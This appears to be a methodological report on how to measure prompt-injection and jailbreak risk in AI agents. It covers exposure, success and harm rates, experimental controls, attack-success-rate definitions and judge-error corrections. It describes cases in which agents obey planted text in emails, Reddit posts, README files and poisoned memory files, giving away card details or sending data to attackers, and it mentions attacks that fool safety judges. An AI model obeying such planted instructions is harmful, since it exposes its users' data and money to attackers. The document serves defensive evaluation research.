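None of the six factors measures how often the attack succeeds, so it would score the same 2.5 whether Gemini followed the planted text one time in fifty or every time. Window of opportunity and user interaction partly reflect how often an attack could reach people, but the researchers rated both by judgment and had no data on how many attackers send such invitations. They call this part of their method "Likelihood/Practicality", but the score measures practicality, meaning how easy the attack is to attempt.

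Because nearly all the scenarios have the same likelihood, their ratings differ almost entirely by impact. Nassi and colleagues rate four of the 14 scenarios as critical, two as very high and four as high. Those ten make up 71% of the total, although the paper reports 73%. Either figure means that most of the outcomes they chose to demonstrate would be bad and that the attacks are easy to try. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed or what share of users is in danger.

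They also rated the effect of the proposed safeguards by judgement, reasoning that an attacker would now need a PhD, expensive hardware and months of preparation. This brings the average down to 1.17, just below the "unlikely" limit of 1.2, and one more point on any factor would have made the attacks "moderately likely". They also assumed that stronger safeguards force attackers to use more resources. The forged-data attack by Choi and colleagues got past safeguards that stopped almost all ordinary injections, which suggests that attackers can sometimes use a new idea instead of expensive hardware.

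Ratings like these can help a company with no record of real attacks decide what to fix first, since it makes sense to start with attacks that are easy and do a lot of damage. They become misleading when someone reads "very likely" as a forecast.

### Three probabilities

A forecast needs three quantities. For one user over one year, the risk of harm from an attack is roughly

P(exposed) × P(attack works | exposed) × P(harm | attack works),

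where the upright bar means "given that". For the email assistant, exposure means that a message with planted instructions reaches the model. The attack works if the assistant carries the instructions out. Harm follows if the user loses something as a result, and it may not follow if the user notices the odd line in the summary and ignores it.

A demonstration provides evidence about only the middle term, the chance that an attack succeeds once the model is exposed to the planted text. The researchers give the model that text themselves, so exposure is certain. They normally use their own accounts or invented data, so nobody is hurt. A single success shows only that the chance of success is greater than zero.

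These invented numbers show how much remains open:

| Case | Exposed in a year | Attack works if exposed | Harm if it works | Risk in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100 |
| C | 1 in 10 | 2% | 20% | 1 in 2,500 |

Any of these products could produce the same demonstration video. The attack works equally often in A and B, yet the risk differs by a factor of a thousand. It works 25 times less often in C than in A, but C's users face 40 times the risk because they encounter it far more often. Even a perfect measurement of the success rate (the middle column) would not be enough to rank the products by risk.

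The formula simplifies harm to all or nothing, so an annoying advertisement counts the same as an emptied bank account. The terms also affect one another. If an attack works well on a popular product, more people will probably try it, which will raise exposure. An estimate from a year with few attacks could therefore soon be out of date.

### How often people meet real attacks

To estimate exposure, researchers have to look for attacks that other people planted. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. They looked for text that a person wouldn't see but software would extract, such as white letters on a white page or type smaller than four points. A language model then classified each hidden passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting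 accident. This flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

Of the 1% of résumés with hidden text, more than 90% contained no instructions. They had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or similar material, which could also fool older software that matches keywords. Applicants were doing this in 2019, before screening with language models was common. The usual definition of indirect prompt injection requires instructions, and the published percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, meet it. Both figures are useful, but they describe different behaviour, and a headline about prompt injection in 1% of résumés would hide that difference.

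The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 86% of the flagged résumés were genuine cases, so a few hundred of the 2,030 may be false alarms. They also checked 100 of the résumés that two separate detectors had cleared, found no hidden text, and call their estimate a conservative lower bound. But if 1% of the cleared résumés contained hidden text, the true total would be about twice as high, and a sample of 100 would still include none of these cases more than a third of the time.

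The choice of detector matters even more. On a test set of 10,000 résumés with 100 confirmed cases, two general-purpose detectors, PromptArmor and PromptGuard, found only 7% and 5% of the cases. A third, DataSentinel, found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. A survey that relied on any of these tools would have produced a very different estimate of exposure.

In the older of the two collections, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. They estimate that in the newer collection the number of manipulated résumés kept growing while the rate fell, because more people were applying.

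Exposure also depends on how many applications an employer receives. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an employer who receives 200 applications has about an 87% chance of getting at least one. The chance is only about 13% for hidden instructions, which are rarer. These figures still cover only attempts. To estimate the other two terms, someone would have to run the same résumés through a screening system with and without the hidden text, and then find out whether any change in scores altered who got interviews.

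Planted instructions are much rarer on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they found genuine injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million, from just 285 hosts.

Many of these injections don't target users. About 80% came from the sites' own operators. In a slightly larger set that included other sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect content from AI systems and 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. The most common template is a request for the model to produce random numbers. Around 1,500 injections were meant to manipulate someone's reputation, which is closer to the danger described in the case studies.

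Eight in a million is not the chance that a web agent meets an injection, because agents don't visit pages at random and injections were less common on the most popular sites. On the other hand, the search could miss disguised or non-English instructions, pages behind a login, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. The figure also has little bearing on email or calendars, where an attacker can send text straight to a chosen victim. Injections may also be increasing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though the analysis didn't estimate how common they were overall.

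Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether real injections work. They randomly selected 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, a format that removes clues that the instruction was hidden. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading, because long pages exceeded the models' input limits and the models gave no usable answer. The tests covered summarising, not complete agents with tools and safeguards.

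The 1.6% figure and Li and colleagues' ten out of ten can both be right. Li and colleagues designed their posts for one agent and one task, while most injections on the web are generic phrases that site owners copy from one another. Multiplying the web's exposure rate by the success rate of a tailored attack would be a mistake, because the people who wrote those pages weren't using that attack. All three terms have to describe the same attack on the same kind of user.

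Harm is the hardest term to estimate. User complaints are one possible source of data. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected complaints about OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study. From more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-tagged issues on the developers' site, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete security concerns. The most common problems were weak access rules, exposed private data, injection and unsafe command execution.

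Akhond and colleagues treat the 162 posts as reports of concerns, not as confirmed, exploitable flaws. One post describes a set-up in which passwords in local files might leak, and the researchers illustrated the danger with dummy passwords. Nobody knows how many people ran OpenClaw without posting about it, or how many suffered a loss and never noticed. The posts are a good list of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate the share of users who were harmed, because dividing 162 by 25,000 gives only the share of posts about security.

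## What comparisons would show that the attack caused the outcome?

An attack caused an outcome if, without the attack, the outcome would not have happened or would have happened less often. Researchers can't run the same session both with and without the attack, so they need experimental controls. The case studies include few comparison runs, and those tend to change several things at once.

Greshake and colleagues mention in a footnote that Bing Chat summarised an article correctly in a run without planted text. But the attacked session also included an earlier conversation in which the chatbot had already made false statements. They thought these statements might have kept steering it towards a wrong summary.

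Two more conditions would help show whether the planted text or the model's own earlier false answers sustain the error. In one, the researcher keeps the planted text but asks for the summary at the start of a new session. If the summary is still wrong, the planted text is enough to cause the error. In the other, the researcher removes the planted text but leaves the earlier false answers in the model's input, which is easy with a mock assistant but may be impossible with a live chatbot. The planted text is the original cause either way, but if the model's false answers sustain the error, deleting the planted text halfway through a conversation won't fix it.

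### The same task with nothing planted

The simplest control removes only the attack, to test whether the product would have done the same thing anyway. The attack's effect is the difference between how often the outcome occurs with the attack and without it. Suppose the email assistant recommends the tea in 12 of 20 runs with the planted sentence. If it never recommends the tea in 20 runs without the sentence, the sentence is the likely cause, but if it does so in 11 of them, the attack had almost no effect.

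Clean runs, which include no attack, matter most when the attacker's goal looks like an ordinary failure. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks in simulated environments. In clean runs, its agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 56% on the user's tasks in one test set and 72% in another. If an attacker's goal had been to stop the agent from finishing its work, a researcher without clean runs would have counted many ordinary failures as successful attacks.

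Everything except the attack has to stay the same, which is easier in a simulation than on the live web. In the benchmark *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), every run starts from a fresh copy of the same environment, and only the user's request, the planted content and the scoring checks vary. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, describes an even closer match, in which software makes the same tool calls once in a clean environment and once with planted text, without a language model. A tool result counts as injected only if it differs from the result of the same call in the clean environment.

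Researchers can also keep the planted text and change the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Running both requests would show whether the product distinguishes these two cases. A study that uses only a vague request, such as "deal with this document", may count ordinary obedience as a successful attack.

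### Harmless text of the same length

Besides containing the planted instruction, an attacked page is longer than a clean one, and the extra text may distract the model or push other material out of its input. To rule this out, researchers can replace the instruction with harmless text of the same length, in the same position and format. For the email assistant, the stranger's message could mention that he drinks the brand of tea, without asking the assistant to do anything. If the tea still appears in the summary, the assistant may just be reporting what the message says.

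The case studies lack this control, but an experiment on a detector shows how much such a control can change a conclusion. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read screenshots. The classifier had to recognise web pages to which they had added a banner containing a malicious instruction. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked page gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

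The classifier reached 0.998. The researchers then kept the banner's position and size and changed what was in it:

| Content of the banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the attack banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

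The classifier detected gibberish as easily as an attack and could not tell the two apart. Most of its near-perfect score therefore seems to come from detecting a banner with text on it, though the 0.718 is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning. The study is small, with 20 browsing sessions in the test set and five harmless instructions, and the researchers added these controls after seeing the first result. The gibberish also kept the attack text's punctuation and mix of characters, so it was not entirely neutral.

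*Extended to Reality* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that rated how plausible objects looked in images of 3D scenes. The model rated objects with injected text about as plausible as objects with neutral text of the same length, and rated objects with no text lower. Neither experiment measured whether an attack succeeded. But an agent could also abandon its task whenever a banner covers part of the screen, in which case gibberish would work as well as a carefully written instruction.

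### The same instruction in a different place

Moving an instruction without changing its wording shows whether its location affects the attack's success. Guo and colleagues did this across 36 places, including code files, emails, calendar entries and web reviews. They counted successes only among runs in which the agent had read the planted text. Counting all runs would have made a project's documentation files look safe, because an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in under 5% of its coding runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files.

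An agent based on GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times more often, on average, in a documentation file than in a code or data file. Results varied widely by attack goal and file. The most successful goal had a rate of 86% in the README file (a project's introductory notes), 61% in a to-do list, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. Two of the seven goals never succeeded, and two succeeded slightly more often in code and data files.

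Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect", the idea that agents trust some parts of their environment more than others. The experiment is good evidence that location matters, but trust is only one possible reason. People write README files to tell others how to work on a project, so an instruction looks less out of place there. In the coding tests, the user also told the agent to look through any setup notes and documentation before starting, which may have given those files extra authority. Repeating the tests without that part of the user's request would show how much it contributed.

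### The Reddit post and the direct link

Li and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons on a commercial product. Their card attack on Computer Use succeeded in all ten trials that used a Reddit post and in none of the ten that used the direct link.

Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. If the route made no difference, the same ten of the 20 runs would have succeeded either way. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten runs get the Reddit post, and only two of them put all ten successes in the same group, either Reddit or link. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a probability of 2 in 184,756, or about 0.00001, for a split this extreme.

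The test cannot show which part of the route caused the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to agents' trust in established platforms, but the post also contained an instruction. In one of their examples, it tells the agent to go to the website and complete the user's request there. An agent that received only the link did not read such an instruction, which might have worked just as well on any other page. The agent also followed a link from a page in one condition and started with the link in the other.

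A full comparison would vary the platform and the instruction separately:

| | Page contains the instruction and the link | Page contains only the link |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10 of 10 | Not reported |
| Unknown website | Not reported | Not reported; the direct link (0 of 10) is the nearest condition |

The most useful missing condition is the same post on an unknown website, with the wording, layout, link and agent's task unchanged. If the agent still gave away the card details in nearly every trial, the post's instruction would be enough and Reddit's reputation would add little. If it never did, the platform would matter, as Li and colleagues think. A result in between would suggest that both contribute. The Reddit page with only a link is also worth testing, because the platform's reputation may help the attack only when the page also contains an instruction.

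Other research makes both explanations plausible. In the placement results, identical text worked better in some places than in others, which fits the trust explanation. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) reports that a fraudulent site had more success getting a coding agent to follow a harmful instruction after first giving the agent useful help. However, the site earned that trust during the task, and an agent may treat a platform's general reputation differently.

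*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which studied instructions planted in papers that models review, varied the instructions' location and wording separately on Gemini 3 Flash. Both mattered, and wording had the largest effect overall. Li and colleagues put all their different posts on Reddit, so those trials can't show what effect using Reddit had.

Knowing whether the site or the instruction caused the outcome would affect what Anthropic should fix. If the agent trusts Reddit too much, the company could make it more cautious about forum posts. If the instruction caused the outcome, an attacker could get around that change by posting the same text on another site.

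Chang and colleagues list nine ways injections can differ, including whether the system treats the source as trusted, whether the user can see the text, and whether it relates to the user's topic. Researchers testing the effect of a trusted source should design the copied page to hold the other eight fixed, so the copied post should be just as visible as the original and just as relevant to a user shopping for a refrigerator. They should also repeat the comparison with several different posts, because all ten successful trials used the same one, and more trials with it would only give a more precise answer about that post.

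### The product with a safeguard on and off

A failed attack doesn't show that a safeguard worked, because the model may have resisted without help. In their tool-use tests, Guo and colleagues examined cases in which an agent read planted instructions but didn't achieve the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4 ignored the instructions in 67% of these cases and openly rejected them in 33%. GPT-4o ignored them in 81%, rejected them in fewer than 1%, and tried but failed to carry them out in the other 18%. Someone who saw only that the attacks failed might have credited a filter with stopping all of them, including those in which the agent tried to comply.

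To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers need to run the same attacks with it on and off. Anthropic did this for its own models in a test of about 600 scenarios. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a similar design in a research testbed for browser agents, with four levels of protection and 80 attack runs in each cell. All the agents used the same language model, so a stronger model could not explain the differences between levels.

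The safeguard also needs testing on tasks without an attack, because a filter that blocked every email would stop every malicious one. Suppose a new filter cuts attack success from 40% to 5%, but also cuts the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant finishes from 90% to 50%. Part of the improvement comes from the assistant doing less work overall. The test therefore needs four conditions: attack and no attack, each with the safeguard on and off. *WebMCP-Phalanx* includes runs without an attack for this reason.

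Outsiders usually can't switch off a live product's safeguards. They could attack the underlying model through the company's developer interface, but this would also change the system prompt, the tools and perhaps the model version. If the attack then succeeded more often, they wouldn't know which change was responsible. The company could run the test itself or give researchers an account that lets them turn off one safeguard at a time.

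Comparing routes of attack can provide evidence, though weaker evidence than an on-off test. Bing Chat ended the session when users typed jailbreaks but not when the jailbreaks were planted in content it read, which suggests that a filter checked only what users typed. However, the model itself may also respond differently to the two kinds of input.

### A simple baseline attack

Researchers who present a new attack technique also need to show that a simpler method would have done worse. For a jailbreak, the simplest baseline is to make the request without the jailbreak as many times as they tried it with the jailbreak.

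Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat. As described earlier, plain requests sampled 50 times scored 83%, compared with a reported 88% for the best jailbreak. The study that reported the 88% compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries but the plain requests only one. Much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the extra tries. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%, so asking plainly 50 times may well have beaten them.

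Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two studies' different judges to agree in most cases, but scoring both sets of answers with one judge would have been better evidence. Llama 2 is also an old model, so we can infer little from these percentages about current products. The baseline is still worth running on any new target.

Chouldechova and colleagues used the same approach to test an earlier suggestion that changing sampling settings, such as temperature, can make a model more likely to comply. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of working. Since the number of tries was the same at every setting, the comparison showed that the settings mattered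 mainly in combination with repetition.

A baseline can also strengthen a claim. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write injections and choose where to put them, using GPT-4o as the practice target. Its attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time in 30 test cases that were not part of the training. Three standard attack templates failed every time, even in the locations the trained model had chosen. The agent read the planted text in all these tests. Since neither location nor exposure can explain the gap, the wording is the likely cause.

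### Random order and judges who don't know the condition

Two conditions can also differ in when they ran. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of agent benchmarks, compares some runs made at least a day apart on a service that offered no fixed model version. It acknowledges that a change by the provider could account for some of the differences. Rerunning the conditions in the same period, in reverse order, would have shown whether it did, but the researchers didn't do this.

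Randomly assigning each run to the attack or the control deals with this problem. Busy servers and unannounced updates may still affect the results, but they are no more likely to affect one condition than the other. Random assignment also justifies the calculation for the Reddit trials, which treats all 184,756 ways of dividing the runs as equally likely. If researchers ran ten Reddit trials one week and ten direct-link trials the next, an update in between could produce the same split, and the calculation would give the same tiny probability.

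With only 20 runs, a random draw might still put most of the attacks first. Researchers can avoid this by interleaving the conditions, for example in pairs of one attack run and one control run, with the order randomized within each pair. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of models as judges, followed an initial fixed-order experiment with one that balanced when each condition ran and which condition it followed. The second kind of balance matters if one run can influence the next. A product with memory may carry something over from an attacked session into a clean one, so each run should also start from a fresh account or a full reset.

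Interleaving test conditions can change a result noticeably. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines attacks that infer information from a shared server's response times. The researchers first tested different levels of competing traffic in separate blocks, then interleaved them. The ranking of the levels stayed the same, but the average measurement at the heaviest level fell by about half, so a claim about the size of the effect based on the separate blocks would have needed correcting.

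Researchers can also check for changes over time. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how models turn written theories into code, sent requests in an order that did not depend on their condition. It then compared early and late results among 320 samples. The largest difference in the models' output was small compared with the ordinary variation between samples.

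The people or models that score the results can also introduce bias. A judge who knows that an email contained a planted sentence may count a passing mention of tea as a successful attack, but treat the same words in a clean run as part of the summary. Blinding prevents this by hiding from the judge which runs included the planted sentence.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a label can strongly influence a model acting as a judge. Ten models scored selections from a shared list of story constraints. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whatever the true source. Without labels, their preference for their own selections disappeared.

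Human raters need the same precaution. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants scored answers from ten models without knowing which model had written each one, and the researchers balanced the order of the answers across participants. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had people check its model judge without knowing the model behind each submission, the experimental condition or the judge's scores.

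A model judge should also score each result in a separate conversation. *AMEL* (2026) examines judges that score many items in one conversation. In a fixed order, the chance of a "no" verdict rose from 7% at the third item to 100% by the fourteenth. In a mixed order, the verdicts did not drift significantly. However, the fixed order put the clearly bad items last, so its results can't show whether the judge drifted or was right about those items.

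Blinding doesn't always work, because some outputs, such as a mailbox summary in a pirate accent, show which condition produced them. Blinding also matters less when success is a recorded event. In the *WebMCP-Phalanx* tests, an attack counted as successful only if the agent called the malicious tool and the stolen data reached its destination. Guo and colleagues used scripts to check whether the attacker had achieved the goal, so a judge's expectations could not affect their counts.

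## What does an attack success rate measure?

Studies differ in how they define both the numerator and the denominator of an attack success rate. The numerator depends on how far an attack must get to count as a success, and on who or what judges that. The denominator may be the number of trials, scenarios, attacker goals or whole products. Even in a well-controlled study, a rate of 60% means little unless the researchers state these choices.

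### How far the attack got

Suppose a stranger's message asks the email assistant to find an old invoice and send it to him. The attack can stop at any of several stages:

| Stage | What happens | Where a researcher would look |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | The stranger's message enters the model's input | Record of the model's input |
| Instruction followed | The model starts looking for the invoice | The model's output |
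| Tool called | The model asks the software to send an email | Log of tool calls |
| Data sent | The invoice leaves for the stranger's address | The receiving mailbox |
| User harmed | The stranger uses the invoice to cheat the user | The user's losses |

A study that counts success at the second stage will usually report a higher rate than one that counts it at the fourth, even if both use the same runs.

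*ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, measures attacks at an early stage and a late stage. Its engagement rate is the share of runs in which the agent interacted with the planted content, and its attack success rate is the share that achieved the attacker's goal. For planted pop-ups the rates were 52.4% and 17.1%, so about two thirds of the runs with engagement did not achieve the attacker's goal. For distracting content the rates were 47.0% and 17.8%. Pop-ups therefore look more dangerous than distracting content by engagement rate, but slightly less dangerous by attack success rate. Engagement still matters for security because it can lead an agent to pages that the attacker controls.

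Rules for when an attack counts as complete also vary in strictness. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, chat and banking tools, checks the details of the agent's action. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to test a safeguard, points out that a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack, even though the agent tried to obey the attacker. This rule suits someone who wants to know whether the attacker gets paid, but someone studying whether the model resists planted instructions would want to count the misdirected transfer as a successful attack.

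In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt, partly because of inaction. The researchers found from the records that the agent often put off financial actions because the requests left out details. They therefore used a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A customer could plausibly give an assistant similar instructions, which may remove the same accidental protection.

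Some attacks are spread over several sessions. OpenClaw and similar agents keep instructions and notes in files that they reload each time, so an attacker who poisons a file in one session can affect later ones. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two stages of such attacks separately. Injection succeeds if outside content, such as a web page, gets the agent to save malicious text in one of its own files or install a malicious add-on. Triggering succeeds if malicious material already there gets the agent to do something harmful during a later task. The benchmark has 150 cases for each stage, plus 30 ordinary injections that start and finish in one session.

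| Product and model | Injection rate | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 44.7% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Nanobot, GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| SeClaw, GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 21.7% |

With GPT-5.4, OpenClaw did worse than Nanobot on injection and better on triggering. A study that measured only injection or only triggering would have ranked the two products more confidently than the evidence allows. On OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally easy to inject, but poisoned files triggered harm far more often with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

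No one measured how often a complete attack on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 works, and multiplying the two rates to get 29% does not give a reliable estimate. The trigger cases start with text that the researchers planted, which may be more effective than whatever an agent writes into its own files after reading a malicious page. The two sets of cases also cover different tasks. Even if both rates came from the same cases, both halves of the attack could have worked in anywhere from 9% to 45% of them, depending on whether the cases that were easy to inject were also easy to trigger.

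There is some evidence that the easiest file to poison may not be the one that does the most damage. Averaged across products, the text file that describes the agent's personality was the easiest to poison, at 42.7%, while the file that holds its operating instructions did the most damage once poisoned, at 50.9%.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memories, handles this better. It multiplies three rates: how often the agent stores the malicious memory, how often it retrieves a stored memory, and how often it acts on a retrieved one. Each later rate covers only cases that passed the previous stage, so the product is a real end-to-end rate. For one set-up, the paper uses the last rate from a different set-up and marks the result as approximate.

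The published figures for the two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, also show why the denominator matters. A rate of 65.0% is impossible with 150 cases, since it would require 97.5 successes. All the published percentages for these two agents fit 60 or 120 cases, so they were probably tested on only some of the files used for the other agents. If so, the rates for Codex and OpenClaw come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

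### Errors by the judge

Once researchers have chosen a stage, a judge decides whether each trial reached it. The judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

Let α be the true success rate of the attack. Out of N trials, αN really succeed, and the judge counts TPR × αN of them. The other (1 − α)N fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − α)N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate that the study will report on average:

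E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks on both systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Per 100 trials, the figures work out as follows:

| | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate | Correct verdicts |
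|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30) | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 80 |
| System B (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% | 80 |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, which counts attacks as successes more readily on A than on B. More trials would not remove the gap and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

In practice, changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The same study found that its judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

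*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. For example, an attack may cause the target model to produce garbled text, which looks unlike the harmful answers the judge was trained on. A judge's accuracy on ordinary harmful answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in an attack study.

Judges' errors can be large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdicts of human raters on 596 model outputs. A classifier trained for the job had a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.974, though about one in six of the outputs it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges had TPRs between 0.06 and 0.65. With a TPR of 0.06, a true success rate of 50% would be reported as roughly 3%. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, so the study should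 be repeated before anyone relies on its exact figures.

Gao also attacked the trained classifier using full access to its weights. In 21 of 30 cases, the attack changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "harmless". An attack can target the judge too, because the judge reads text that the attack helped to produce.

Scripts that check recorded events avoid many of these problems, but they can also be wrong. If the attacker's goal is to delete a file that never existed, a script that checks whether the file is missing will report a success before the agent has done anything. Li, Hu and colleagues check for such cases and discard them.

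A scorer's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it detects successful attacks. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of the judgments they checked. This is reassuring, but the figure combines judgments about the user's task with judgments about the attack, and false positives with false negatives. If an attack succeeded 3% of the time, a scorer that never reported a success would still match the annotators' judgments of the attack 97% of the time.

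### Correcting for the judge

If researchers know the two error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, and for system B (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60. Both come to 50%, as they should. Epidemiologists have used the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

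*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains when an uncorrected rate is too high or too low. With system A's judge, the reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75% and too low whenever it is above. When the true rate is low, the judge has many failures to miscount as successes and few successes to miss. If an attack on a well-protected product works 1% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of only 0.05 will report about 6%, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes.

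To estimate the error rates, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both humans and the judge have labelled. The limited size of this sample adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose humans have confirmed 100 real successes and 100 real failures for system A, and these give the error rates in the table above. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate would be 50% give or take 9 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of attack trials. With 100 trials, the margin would be about 18 points. The uncorrected rate from the same 100 trials would have a smaller margin, about 10 points, but it would be centred on 60%, which is too high.

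The correction works badly when the judge is poor. It divides by TPR − FPR, so if that difference is 0.1, any error in the numerator grows tenfold. If the difference is zero, the judge's verdicts contain no information about success and the formula is undefined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends publishing the difference and its margin of error alongside any corrected rate.

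Fiedler's more important warning is against calibrating a judge on one model and using the result for another. This saves a lot of human labelling, but it can make a comparison worse than no correction. In the example above, a researcher who calibrated the judge on system A and used A's error rates to correct system B's result would get (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 27%. The false gap between two identical systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

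He found the same problem in real data, though with exam questions rather than attacks. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, the difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for one small model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of the two subjects he studied in detail, using the same judge error rates for both models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A study that ranks products needs a calibration set for each product and, given how judges respond to garbled text, probably for each attack.

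### Defining the quantity

A perfect judge would still leave open what the rate is an estimate of. Statisticians call the target an estimand, the exact quantity in the world that a measured rate is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define it for jailbreaks through a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion is the rule that a fully informed expert would apply to decide whether an output counts. The judge is only a stand-in for it.
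- The goal distribution describes which goals attackers have and how common each one is. The list of test requests is a sample from it, or ought to be.
- The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as what the attacker knows, how many tries are allowed and whether the attacker could practise on the target.

Changing any one of these changes the quantity, so two rates can differ although nobody made a mistake in measuring either.

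The success criterion is often flawed before a judge applies it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rule against political campaigning. That study reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models. As Chouldechova and colleagues read the policy, complying would clearly break the rule for one of the ten requests, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, so a "yes" was enough to count as a successful attack.

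*BrowseSafe++* (2026), which attacked seven web agents on 1,024 tasks, shows how the mix of attack goals affects the overall success rate. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others to change something in an application. Against the agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, 40.6% of the first kind and 7.9% of the second succeeded, for an overall rate of 30.7%. These figures imply that about 70% of the tasks had answer-only goals. Reversing the proportions would have lowered the overall rate to about 18% without any change to the agent or the attacks. Either mix is valid, but the 7.9% is more relevant to a company worried about unauthorised purchases.

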